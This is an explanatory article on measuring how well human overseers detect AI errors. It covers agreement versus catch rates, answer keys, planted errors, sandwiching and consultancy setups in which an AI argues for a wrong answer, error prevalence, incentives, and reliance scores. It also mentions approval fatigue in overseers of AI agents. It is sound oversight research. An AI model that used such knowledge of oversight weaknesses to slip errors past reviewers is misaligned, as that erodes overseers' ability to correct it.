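# Measuring whether human overseers can tell when an AI is wrong on a given case

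## What is measured, and why agreement with the AI does not show it

Human oversight of AI means having a person watch what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. For example, a radiologist might correct an AI-written scan report, or a programmer might approve or refuse changes that an AI coding agent proposes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts error detection among the ways oversight can reduce harm: the person identifies an inadequate output and decides whether to override it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) separates the power to intervene from "epistemic access", which is knowing when and how to intervene. A person can have a working stop button, for instance, without knowing when to press it.

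European law already relies on overseers being able to tell when an AI is wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system's output (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring and credit tools, according to the National Law Review, and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade body.

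AI safety depends on the same ability, because human approval is often the last check on AI agents whose mistakes can be harmful or irreversible. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that having a human overseer does not make oversight reliable. People who face a stream of permission requests can develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. A log of such approvals would show almost perfect agreement between the person and the AI.

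### Four outcomes

An experiment on this ability needs an overseer, who judges an AI's outputs and may accept or reject them. It also needs an answer key, a record made beforehand of which outputs are right and which are wrong, that the experimenter keeps from the overseer. Outside the laboratory there is often no answer key. This is one reason Laux and Ruschemeier expect the duty on automation bias to be hard to enforce, since for many decisions it will be difficult, perhaps impossible, to say what the unbiased outcome would have been.

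Every decision falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the overseer accepted or rejected the output and whether the output was right according to the answer key. The terms in the table come from *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), which uses "adherence" for accepting an output and "overriding" for rejecting it. The last two columns describe two invented overseers, A and B, who judge the same 100 outputs, 90 of them right.

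| Output | Decision | Term | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | Correct adherence | 81 | 87 |
| Right | Reject | Wrong overriding | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong | Accept | Wrong adherence | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong | Reject | Correct overriding | 1 | 7 |

The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the overseer's final answer matches the AI's. It is 90% for both A (81 + 9 cases in 100) and B (87 + 3). The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects. A catches 1 of the 10 errors and B catches 7. The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects. It is 9 in 90 for A, or 10%, and 3 in 90 for B, or about 3%. A therefore rejects 10% of outputs whether they are right or wrong, which is no better than rejecting outputs at random at the same rate.

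The reason agreement hides this is visible once it is written out:

agreement rate = (AI accuracy × share of right outputs accepted) + (AI error rate × share of wrong outputs accepted)

For A the sum is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.90, and for B it is 0.9 × 0.967 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.90. The catch rate affects only the last factor, the share of wrong outputs accepted, which is one minus the catch rate and is multiplied by the AI's error rate. When AI accuracy and agreement are both 90%, the catch rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, with the false-alarm rate falling from 11% to zero as the catch rate rises. Agreement depends even less on the catch rate when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is right 99% of the time, then for a given false-alarm rate, catching every error instead of none changes agreement by only one percentage point.

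Agreement is practical to measure because it requires only a log of accepted and rejected outputs, not an answer key. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither measure records whether the AI was right when people went along with it. An overseer may also agree with the AI because they had already reached the same answer alone. Some measures, such as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, therefore take account of the overseer's initial answer, given before seeing the AI's output.

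### How little a level of reliance settles

Agreement does not determine the accuracy of the final decisions either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study in which overseers decided whether to lend money on 12 applications, with a recommendation from an AI that was right on 8 of them. There were only two choices, so rejecting a recommendation meant giving the other answer. An overseer who followed the AI on 8 applications would reject its recommendation on the other four. If those four were the AI's errors, all 12 final decisions would be right. If the AI was right on all four, the overseer would get those wrong and also accept the AI's four errors, so only 4 of the 12 decisions would be right. With the same AI and the same rate of agreement, accuracy could be as low as 33%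 or as high as 100%.

Schoeffer and colleagues derive the range for any two-choice task in which the AI does better than chance. Write *p* for the AI's accuracy and *a* for the agreement rate, both as fractions. Their result, which they state in three cases, comes down to this: final accuracy lies between |*p* + *a* − 1| and 1 − |*p* − *a*|. The range closes up as *a* approaches 1, because an overseer who accepts everything is exactly as accurate as the AI. With *p* at two thirds and *a* at 90%, it runs from 56.7% to 76.7%. (Jakubik and colleagues print 43.3% to 77.7% for this case, which is a slip in the arithmetic.)

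Where an overseer falls within the range depends on discrimination, which is how well the overseer separates wrong outputs from right ones, apart from any general habit of accepting or rejecting. Schoeffer and colleagues give the expected accuracy of an overseer with no discrimination as *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*). When *a* and *p* are both two thirds, that is about 56%, worse than the 67% that comes from accepting every recommendation. If the 100 outputs in the table are answers to two-choice questions, overseer A gets 82 final answers right, exactly as the formula predicts, while B gets 94.

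Under the formula, expected accuracy rises with *a* if the AI is right more than half the time. Anything that makes overseers more compliant therefore tends to make their decisions more accurate, even if they get no better at spotting errors.

Something close to this happened in an experiment on used-car prices by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Each of the 240 overseers judged whether the asking price in 16 listings was reasonable or too high. An AI gave its opinion on every listing and was right on 75% of them by design. Three car experts supplied the correct answers. Some overseers saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, with a written explanation of each verdict. Agreement with the AI rose from 64.9% with the plainest display to 74.1% with the richest,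 and accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%.

The richer display raised accuracy, which on its own would look like better oversight, but the catch rate fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. That fall may be chance, since each overseer saw only four wrong verdicts and a test across all four versions of the display found no detectable difference. In a pooled comparison, though, displays with separate verdicts, with or without explanations, had a lower catch rate (35.8% against 41.9%, *p* = 0.04). Overseers also showed no sign of better discrimination. At the two agreement rates, an overseer who could not tell right verdicts from wrong ones would score 57.5% and 62.1% on average. The actual overseers scored between four and five points higher each time, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but it barely changed. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from accepting more verdicts, and even with the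 richer display, overseers scored well below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every one.

### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Many studies ask people how much they trust an AI, but the answers do not measure oversight. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, made the distinction that most later work follows: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Trust here means the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, which also depends on other things. An operator may trust an automatic system and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

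Overseers' stated reliance on an AI system partly predicts their tendency to follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between the two, which leaves about four fifths of the variation in following unexplained. Overseers who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report *lower* reliance, so a higher reliance score on a questionnaire is not clear evidence of better checking.

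Discrimination is an ability that can't be inferred from how much an overseer trusts the AI or how often they follow it. Overseer A could sensibly believe that the AI is right nine times in ten, follow it nine times in ten, and still be useless as a check. Lee and See draw a similar distinction between calibration, which is how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do, and resolution, which is how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A's trust is well calibrated, but A has no sense of which tenth of the outputs to worry about.

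The same gap makes the terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" ambiguous. Schoeffer and colleagues define them by totals, so an overseer over-relies when the agreement rate is above the AI's accuracy and under-relies when it is below. By this definition A and B do neither, since both follow a 90% accurate AI 90% of the time. Other researchers count case by case, so that accepting a wrong output is over-reliance and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. By this definition A over-relies nine times and under-relies nine times, and B does each three times. A claim that an interface "reduces over-reliance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. The case-by-case count uses the correct answer for each case, but both error rates still need to be reported, because an overseer can eliminate over-reliance by rejecting every output.

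### Where the measures come from

Recording a person's answer before and after advice is a method from psychology. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the judge-advisor system, in which one person, the judge, usually forms an opinion, receives a recommendation from an advisor and then makes the final decision. When the answer is a number, researchers often compute the "weight of advice", which is the distance the judge moves divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. A judge who first estimates that two cities are 100 km apart, is told 200 km and settles on 150 km has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This measures how far the advice moved the judge, but not whether the advice was good enough to justify the move.

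Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice are ideas carried over from research on automation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures, and "disuse" for neglect of automation, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits of installing them.

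A judge who forms a first opinion must be able to attempt the task, and a ship's crew can in principle check the ship's position. Scalable oversight, a line of research in AI safety, instead covers methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided. Such methods are already needed in practice. Mitchell and colleagues note that AI agents generate intermediate steps and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Accepting and rejecting still produce the same four outcomes, but the answer key has to come from someone who knows more than the overseer. The overseer's initial answer, if they can give one, may be little better than a guess.

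## Choosing the cases, the errors and the comparison groups

A catch rate depends on the design of the test as well as on the overseer. The same person can catch a much larger share of the errors in one set than in another. Before running trials, the experimenter must decide where the correct answers come from, how the wrong outputs arise, how common they are, and what the overseer sees and when.

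### The answer key

When no test can settle what is right, experimenters usually ask several experts. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) used dog X-rays that 10 to 13 radiologists had read independently, and counted a finding as present if at least half of them had reported it. The radiologists often disagreed, partly because the study favoured images with low agreement to make the task hard. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.44, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. A vote gives an answer even when experts split seven to six, but an overseer who sides with the six may not be wrong.

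Experts can also all make the same mistake. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos, first alone and then with access to an AI's scores and comments. One video on cell division put DNA replication in the wrong phase. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged the mistake. If the answer key had been based on the experts' first ratings, the AI's valid criticism would have counted as an error. Instead, a researcher settled the key after reading the experts' ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments. This can correct the key in such cases, but it may also bias the key towards the AI's judgements. After the experts saw the AI's scores, their average error on a five-point scale fell by 0.14 points measured against this key, and by 0.05 to 0.10 points measured against keys based only on their own first ratings.

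If the overseers are not experts, the experimenter can hold back the experts' answers until the end. This is sandwiching, a test in which non-experts oversee an AI on questions whose answers experts know. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, trace the technique to a 2021 proposal by Cotra and describe a test of it by Bowman and colleagues in 2022. In the version in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert uses the method under test to supervise the AI, and the expert only evaluates the result. The method succeeds to the extent that it closes the gap between non-expert and expert supervision.

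Sandwiching provides an answer key for tasks that overseers cannot do, but only if someone else can do them. It also requires overseers who lack the relevant expertise, which the experimenter can check by asking them to answer without help. Recchia and colleagues did this with two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Their overseers were right 55% of the time before consulting the AI, slightly better than guessing.

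Some tasks allow an answer key that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For computer code, the experimenter can run hidden tests, which are automated checks that neither the AI nor the overseer has seen. If the tests are sound, failing one shows that the code is wrong, but passing them all shows only that nothing broke in the situations tested. An overseer who spots a real bug outside those situations will be wrongly marked as raising a false alarm. For mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, but it can't confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question in words.

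Later outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, can also serve as an answer key. They are independent of both the AI and the experts, but they are noisy. If the AI correctly estimates an applicant's risk of default at 10% and recommends lending, about one in ten such applicants will still default, and the AI's sound advice will be recorded as an error that no overseer could have caught. Applicants the lender turned away have no repayment outcome to check.

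Even a small error rate in the answer key can badly distort the measured catch rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that an overseer rejects 80 of those and 45 of the 900 right ones. The true catch rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. If the key is wrong on a random 5% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones, it lists 140 outputs as wrong, of which only 95 are. The overseer rejects 76 of those 95 but only about two of the 45 right ones, so the measured catch rate is 78 in 140, or 56%. The false-alarm rate rises only from 5% to 5.4%. The catch rate changes much more because right outputs are so much more common than wrong ones that mislabeling 5% of them makes up almost a third of the listed errors.

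That calculation assumes that the key's mistakes are unrelated to the overseer's. If the people who made the key tend to miss the same errors as the overseer, the bias reverses and the measured catch rate is too high. Suppose the key is perfect except that it misses 15 of the 20 errors that the overseer also misses. Those 15 are then counted as correct outputs that the overseer rightly accepted, and the catch rate rises from 80% to 94% (80 of 85).

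Rechecking the key only where it disagrees with the AI makes the AI look better than it is, because errors that the key and the AI share go uncorrected. A fairer check includes a random sample of cases where the two agree. Dropping disputed cases also makes the key more reliable, but it removes many of the hardest decisions. Fogliato and colleagues kept every case and repeated part of their analysis on findings that radiologists rarely disagree about.

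### Where the wrong outputs come from

The AI's own mistakes are the natural choice for a test, because overseers will face them in use. But they are scarce if the AI is good, and somebody has to find them first, which affects which ones end up in the test. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used two sets of faulty code written by OpenAI's ChatGPT. In one set, a human rater had already noticed the bug during ordinary work. In the other, paid contractors had edited ChatGPT's answers to insert bugs. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average. However, the natural set left out bugs that raters overlook, because a person had already caught every bug in it, so the comparison doesn't show that inserted errors are harder to catch than natural ones in general.

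McAleese and colleagues also asked the contractors to confirm that an AI critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both them and AI critics to find.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found the opposite pattern with an automated check on an AI's answers to database questions. The experimenters planted eight kinds of error in correct answers. The check withheld every answer with four of these kinds of error and 70% to 90% of the answers with the others, but only 43.7% of the AI's own wrong answers. The planted errors came from the same checklist that the check was built around, so it was best suited to catch them. No human overseers took part, but the same could happen to people trained on a list of typical mistakes and then tested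 on that list.

A planted error may also not be the one the experimenter intended. For *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), researchers had GPT-4 write radiology reports that each contained one specified mistake, and a radiologist and a trainee checked 198 of them. Left-right swaps came out as intended in 95% of reports, but negation errors did in only 63%. For *FLAWS* (2025), researchers had AI models plant errors in scientific papers. The models at first sometimes produced superficial or stylistic slips, so the researchers changed the instructions to require a core conceptual flaw that fits its surroundings and that a reader can detect from the text alone.

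Experimenters also need to check that the errors they plant are valid. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the AI's scores, then discarded eight of the changes because experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. On the remaining 26, the experts' catch rate was 44%, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The catch rate was 29% when the altered score was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. An experimenter can therefore make the same overseers look much better by planting larger errors.

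Even valid planted errors may not represent the errors that occur naturally. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in 10 papers and spread evenly over categories. Real papers may have far more errors in some categories than in others, and the paper says it is unknown how well its results carry over to natural errors. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, argue that planting can supply enough test cases when natural errors are too rare, but that it measures detection only of the kinds of error planted. A study that uses both planted and natural errors should report a catch rate for each. It should also check that the editing leaves no trace, such as a change of style, since an overseer could learn to spot the edits without understanding the mistake.

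Some experimenters invent the AI's verdict and leave the case unchanged. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed six radiologists 90 chest X-rays with sham AI results. Twelve of the results were deliberately wrong, with eight false positives and four false negatives. This method gives experimenters full control over the number and kind of errors, but it is less realistic, because a real AI tends to make mistakes on particular kinds of case, and an overseer who works with it for months may learn which. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI.

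A third source of errors is an AI instructed to argue for a wrong answer. In consultancy, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, a single AI or human expert argues to the overseer for one answer. The experimenter assigns the right answer in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half, so an overseer who accepts everything is only 50% accurate. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend, so its errors are ones it would make anyway. The name comes from Roger (2024), whose version also trains the AI on how convincing evaluators find it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) use the term without requiring that training.

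An AI in consultancy that has to defend an answer it would not have chosen may argue badly, especially if its developers trained it to be truthful. Overseers may notice this, but they don't get that clue when the AI makes a sincere mistake. In consultancy, overseers also have no reason to assume that the AI is probably right, although that assumption is reasonable for most deployed systems. Recchia and colleagues chose a form of open consultancy because they wanted to see what happens when overseers know the answer that a usually reliable AI really gives.

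The AI's outputs should be fixed before the experiment begins, whatever their source. Recchia and colleagues recorded whether an AI's direct answer to each question was right, then let overseers talk to the AI live. In 72 conversations, the overseer reached the right answer although the AI's recorded answer was wrong. But in 20 of those, the AI supported the right answer throughout, so the overseers may simply have believed it. If the method being tested includes live conversation, the experimenter has to score each transcript by the answer the AI actually argued for.

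### How many outputs should be wrong

Experiments differ widely in how often the AI is wrong. It was wrong on 6% of findings in the study by Fogliato and colleagues, on 13% of X-rays in the study by Bernstein and colleagues, and on 25% of cases in the studies by Mishra and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues.

A catch rate computed from only two or three errors per overseer is very imprecise, so it is statistically better to make half the outputs wrong. A realistic test would include far fewer errors. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts the standard laboratory search task, where the target appears on half the trials, with breast screening in North America, where three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer.

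People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*). When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them, even though they knew the proportion. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

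Professionals show a similar effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added known cases to the normal workload of 14 radiologists who read mammograms, raising the share with disease from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising an added case. The 14 missed a larger share of cancers than six of them did in a laboratory test where cancer was common. People in both studies were looking for disease rather than checking an AI, but an overseer who expects nearly every output to be right is in much the same position. A test in which half the outputs are wrong therefore probably overstates the share of errors the overseer would catch at work.

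In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 overseers to decide from ten symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The overseers answered first, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then revise. Each worked with two AI tools, one trained on equal numbers of the three diseases and one trained mostly on dengue. Both tools were right on 30 of the 60 cases shown, so error prevalence did not vary, but the mix of diseases and where the errors fell did.

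Reliance still changed sharply. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which an overseer who was first wrong switched to the AI's right answer. It was 0.55 with the balanced tool and 0.12 with the dengue-heavy one. Relative self-reliance is the share in which an overseer who was first right resisted the AI's wrong answer. It was 0.58 with the balanced tool and 0.75 with the dengue-heavy one. Overseers were misled less often by the dengue-heavy tool's errors, but they also rarely took its correct advice when their first answer was wrong.

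von Felten and colleagues suggest that overseers noticed the tool's bias and stopped relying on it. The instructions may also have contributed. Overseers had read that dengue was very rare in Europe, yet the test cases for the second tool over-represented it. Someone who took the instructions seriously would have doubted a diagnosis of dengue and, when it was right, scored as under-relying. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough to make two sets of outputs comparable. The experimenter also has to report which kinds of case the errors fall on, and make sure that the test does not contradict what overseers have been told.

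No single error rate suits both the main comparison and a test of how overseers would perform in deployment. One solution is to run the main comparison with a quarter or half of the outputs wrong, and give a separate group a realistic share of wrong outputs to see how far the catch rate drops. The separate group will need many more people, but its catch rate is the one that matters for deployment.

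### Instructions, feedback, pay and time

The instructions affect how often overseers expect the AI to be wrong. Recchia and colleagues told overseers that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Dong and colleagues warned experts that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, but did not mention that some scores were deliberately false. Both instructions are accurate and don't reveal how many errors to expect. An exact accuracy figure is useful if overseers would have one in practice, but it should match the test set. If overseers are told that the AI is 95% accurate but half the outputs in the test set are wrong, the results will depend on how quickly they stop believing the instructions.

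Feedback can change how common errors seem, even when a test fixes their actual prevalence. In a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the images they wanted labelled, in both conditions. They mixed in other images on which people learned the right answer after responding. When half of these feedback images showed cancer instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images and raised more false alarms. If real overseers rarely learn whether they were right, a test should hold back feedback until the end.

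Paying overseers for each correct decision can reward inattention. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe a hypothetical study with 20 cases and $0.50 for each correct decision. If the AI in such a study were right 90% of the time, an overseer who accepted everything without looking would earn $9 of a possible $10. Paying more for each caught error makes checking worthwhile, but it also makes overseers more inclined to reject the AI's answers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep overseers vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

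Experiments with financial incentives give mixed results. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), having money at stake made people more likely to override the AI's advice. Recchia and colleagues found that a £6 bonus had no effect, but the incentive was indirect. Overseers earned it only if imitating the questioning in their conversation later raised the same AI's accuracy on similar questions by at least ten percentage points, and nobody achieved this.

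Time limits should match the time overseers would have in the intended use. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues took a median of about 50 minutes per example, far longer than most people would spend approving a step by an AI agent. A good catch rate under those conditions is weak evidence that people would catch errors in a ten-second glance. Recording how long each decision takes is useful even without a limit. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped overseers find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Without separate records of time, confidence and accuracy, the display could have appeared to make overseers better at checking.

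### Before or after seeing the AI's output

Twenty of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis asked for an initial answer before showing the AI's. Four, some of them in papers with several experiments, showed the case and the AI's output together. Without an initial answer, the experimenter cannot tell whether the AI changed the overseer's mind, and so cannot compute relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance.

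However, asking overseers for an initial answer before they see the AI's output may change the behaviour under study. It forces them to think about the case before the AI can influence them, and it may make them reluctant to change their answer. If overseers in the real workflow see the AI's output at once, the experiment would be measuring a different kind of oversight.

Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers first, then saw the AI's assessment and could change them. In both groups, a red triangle marked each finding the AI rated at least 60% likely.

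Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings when the AI's answers appeared immediately and on 89% when they appeared second. The difference was statistically significant, but a radiologist who left the form unchanged would also have agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, because every answer was preset to "no" and the AI flagged only 11%.

The red triangles show the AI's influence more clearly. The AI rates findings just below and just above the 60% threshold almost the same, but only those above it get a triangle. Crossing the threshold raised the chance that radiologists would report the finding by 24 percentage points when they saw the AI's assessment from the start, and by 11 points when they gave their own answer first.

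The radiologists who had answered first were less influenced by the AI. On findings where experts seldom disagree, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. With so few radiologists, that four-point advantage could easily be chance. When the AI was right, they scored 94%, compared with 96% for the others. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in the two groups, at 90% and 91%, and both were less accurate than the AI, which scored 94%.

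The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's assessment later revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. A study of this group alone would have suggested that radiologists largely ignore the AI, but those who saw its assessment at once followed it more. Giving an initial answer did not take extra time, since both groups averaged a little over three minutes per X-ray.

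Researchers can collect initial answers without asking for them moments before the AI's output appears. Guo and colleagues imagine a study in which people judge all 20 cases alone, then judge them again with the AI. Bernstein and colleagues had radiologists read the X-rays without AI in the first of four sessions. But people may remember the cases or improve with practice. Dong and colleagues could not separate the effect of the AI from that of a second look, because no group had rated the videos twice without the AI. Researchers can also show the AI's output immediately in the main experiment, as in real use, and collect initial answers from a separate random group.

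### Comparison groups

Four comparisons are needed to tell whether an aid, such as an explanation or an AI critic, improves oversight.

- **Overseer alone.** People answer the cases without any AI output. Their accuracy shows whether the task is within their reach and what the AI's output adds or takes away.
- **AI alone.** This is the deference baseline, the accuracy reached by accepting every output. It requires no participants, only the answer key. Mishra and colleagues' overseers became more accurate with a richer display but still did worse than the AI by itself, which a comparison of displays alone would not have revealed.
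- **Overseer with the plain output.** This group sees what the AI produces in ordinary use.
- **Overseer with the aid under test.** Only the difference between this group and the previous one can be credited to the aid.

Guo and colleagues take the better of the first two scores as the minimum that a person and an AI together should beat. If the aid gives its own verdicts, it also needs its own score. Gan and Gan recommend testing an automated checker on the same cases as the people who use it, since it may have information that they fail to use. McAleese and colleagues compared contractors alone, AI critics alone and contractors helped by a critic. The helped contractors caught about as many bugs as the critics alone but reported fewer that did not exist. If the study had compared them only with unaided contractors, readers could have mistaken the whole gain in bugs caught for better human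 judgement.

Researchers should assign overseers to groups at random and show every group the same cases. Having each overseer work in every condition requires fewer people, but what they learn in one condition carries over to the next. For example, someone who has seen a critic point out a certain kind of mistake may keep looking for it in a later condition without the critic.

### An example protocol

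Suppose an insurer uses an AI to advise its claims handlers. For each case, the AI gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a home-insurance policy covers a particular loss, with a short reason. The insurer wants to know whether a second AI, a critic that flags doubtful answers, helps handlers catch the first AI's mistakes.

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Answer key | Three senior adjusters answer every case independently, without seeing either AI's output. The analysis treats cases on which they disagree separately. |
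| Wrong outputs | Mostly the AI's own mistakes on past claims, plus some planted errors that two other adjusters have confirmed. Each kind gets its own catch rate. |
| Fixed material | All answers, reasons and flags are saved in advance and identical for everyone who sees them. |
| Error prevalence | 10 wrong outputs among the 40 that each handler sees, except in group 5. |
| Instructions | The AI is usually right but sometimes wrong. This is true in every group. |
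| Feedback | None until the end. |
| Pay | £0.10 for accepting a right output and £0.30 for rejecting a wrong one. Handlers without AI output get £0.15 per right answer. |
| Time | No limit, but the software records the time spent on each case. |

Chance assigns each handler to one of five groups:

1. No AI output.
2. The AI's answer and reason, shown with the case.
3. The same, with the critic's flags.
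4. An initial answer first, then the AI's answer and reason.
5. The same display as group 2, but with only 2 wrong outputs in 40.

The experimenter also scores the AI and the critic alone on the same cases. In groups 2 to 4, accepting everything and rejecting everything both earn £3 of a possible £6.

The difference between groups 2 and 3 in catch rate and false-alarm rate answers the insurer's question. If group 3 catches more errors than group 2 but no more than the critic does alone, the handlers may only be passing on the critic's flags. Group 4 shows how often handlers switch to the AI's answer, and comparing its final answers with group 2's shows whether answering first changed handlers' decisions. Group 5 shows how much vigilance drops when errors are rare. It needs five times as many handlers as group 2 to collect the same number of judgements on wrong outputs.

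## Scoring how overseers respond to right and wrong answers

When overseers give an initial answer, researchers have three records per case: the overseer's first answer, the AI's output and the overseer's final answer. Researchers have devised more than a dozen measures from these records and the answer key. Several measures share a name, and the same overseer can look careful on one measure and gullible on another. Scoring a single dataset with every measure shows the differences most clearly.

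### One dataset, many scores

In this invented example, an overseer answers each of 100 two-choice questions, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. The AI is right on 80 questions and wrong on 20. Because there are only two choices, an overseer who disagrees with a wrong AI answer must be right. The overseer's first answer, the AI's answer and the overseer's final answer can each be right or wrong, so each case follows one of eight patterns.

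| AI's output | Initial answer | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right (agrees with the AI) | Right | 56 |
| Right | Right (agrees with the AI) | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong (disagrees) | Right (switches) | 12 |
| Right | Wrong (disagrees) | Wrong (keeps first answer) | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong (agrees with the AI) | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong (agrees with the AI) | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Right (disagrees) | Wrong (switches) | 3 |
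| Wrong | Right (disagrees) | Right (keeps first answer) | 9 |

Working alone, the overseer gets 68 answers right (56 + 12). After seeing the AI's outputs, the overseer gets 77 right (56 + 12 + 9), which is still below the deference baseline of 80.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction (the agreement rate) | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 79/100 = 79% |
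| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 15/36 = 42% |
| Over-reliance, all cases | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | 11/20 = 55% |
| Under-reliance, all cases | Right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs | 12/80 = 15% |
| Over-reliance, disagreements only | Switches to wrong outputs ÷ initial disagreements with wrong outputs | 3/12 = 25% |
| Under-reliance, disagreements only | Refusals to switch to right outputs ÷ initial disagreements with right outputs | 12/24 = 50% |
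| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches from a wrong answer to a right output ÷ cases first wrong with the AI right | 12/24 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept against a wrong output ÷ cases first right with the AI wrong | 9/12 = 75% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final answers after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 21/36 = 58% |

Several of these measures express the same quantity in different forms. Over all cases, over-reliance is 100% minus the catch rate, and under-reliance is the false-alarm rate. When only disagreements in a two-choice task are counted, over-reliance is 100% minus RSR, and under-reliance is 100% minus RAIR.

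The overseer's main fault seems to depend on which cases are counted. Across all cases, the overseer accepted 55% of wrong outputs and rejected 15% of right ones, which suggests over-reliance. Across disagreements only, the overseer accepted 25% of wrong outputs and rejected 50% of right ones, which suggests under-reliance. The rates differ because the first count includes 64 cases in which the overseer had already reached the AI's answer. Both were wrong in eight of these, which raises the over-reliance rate, and right in the other 56, which lowers the under-reliance rate.

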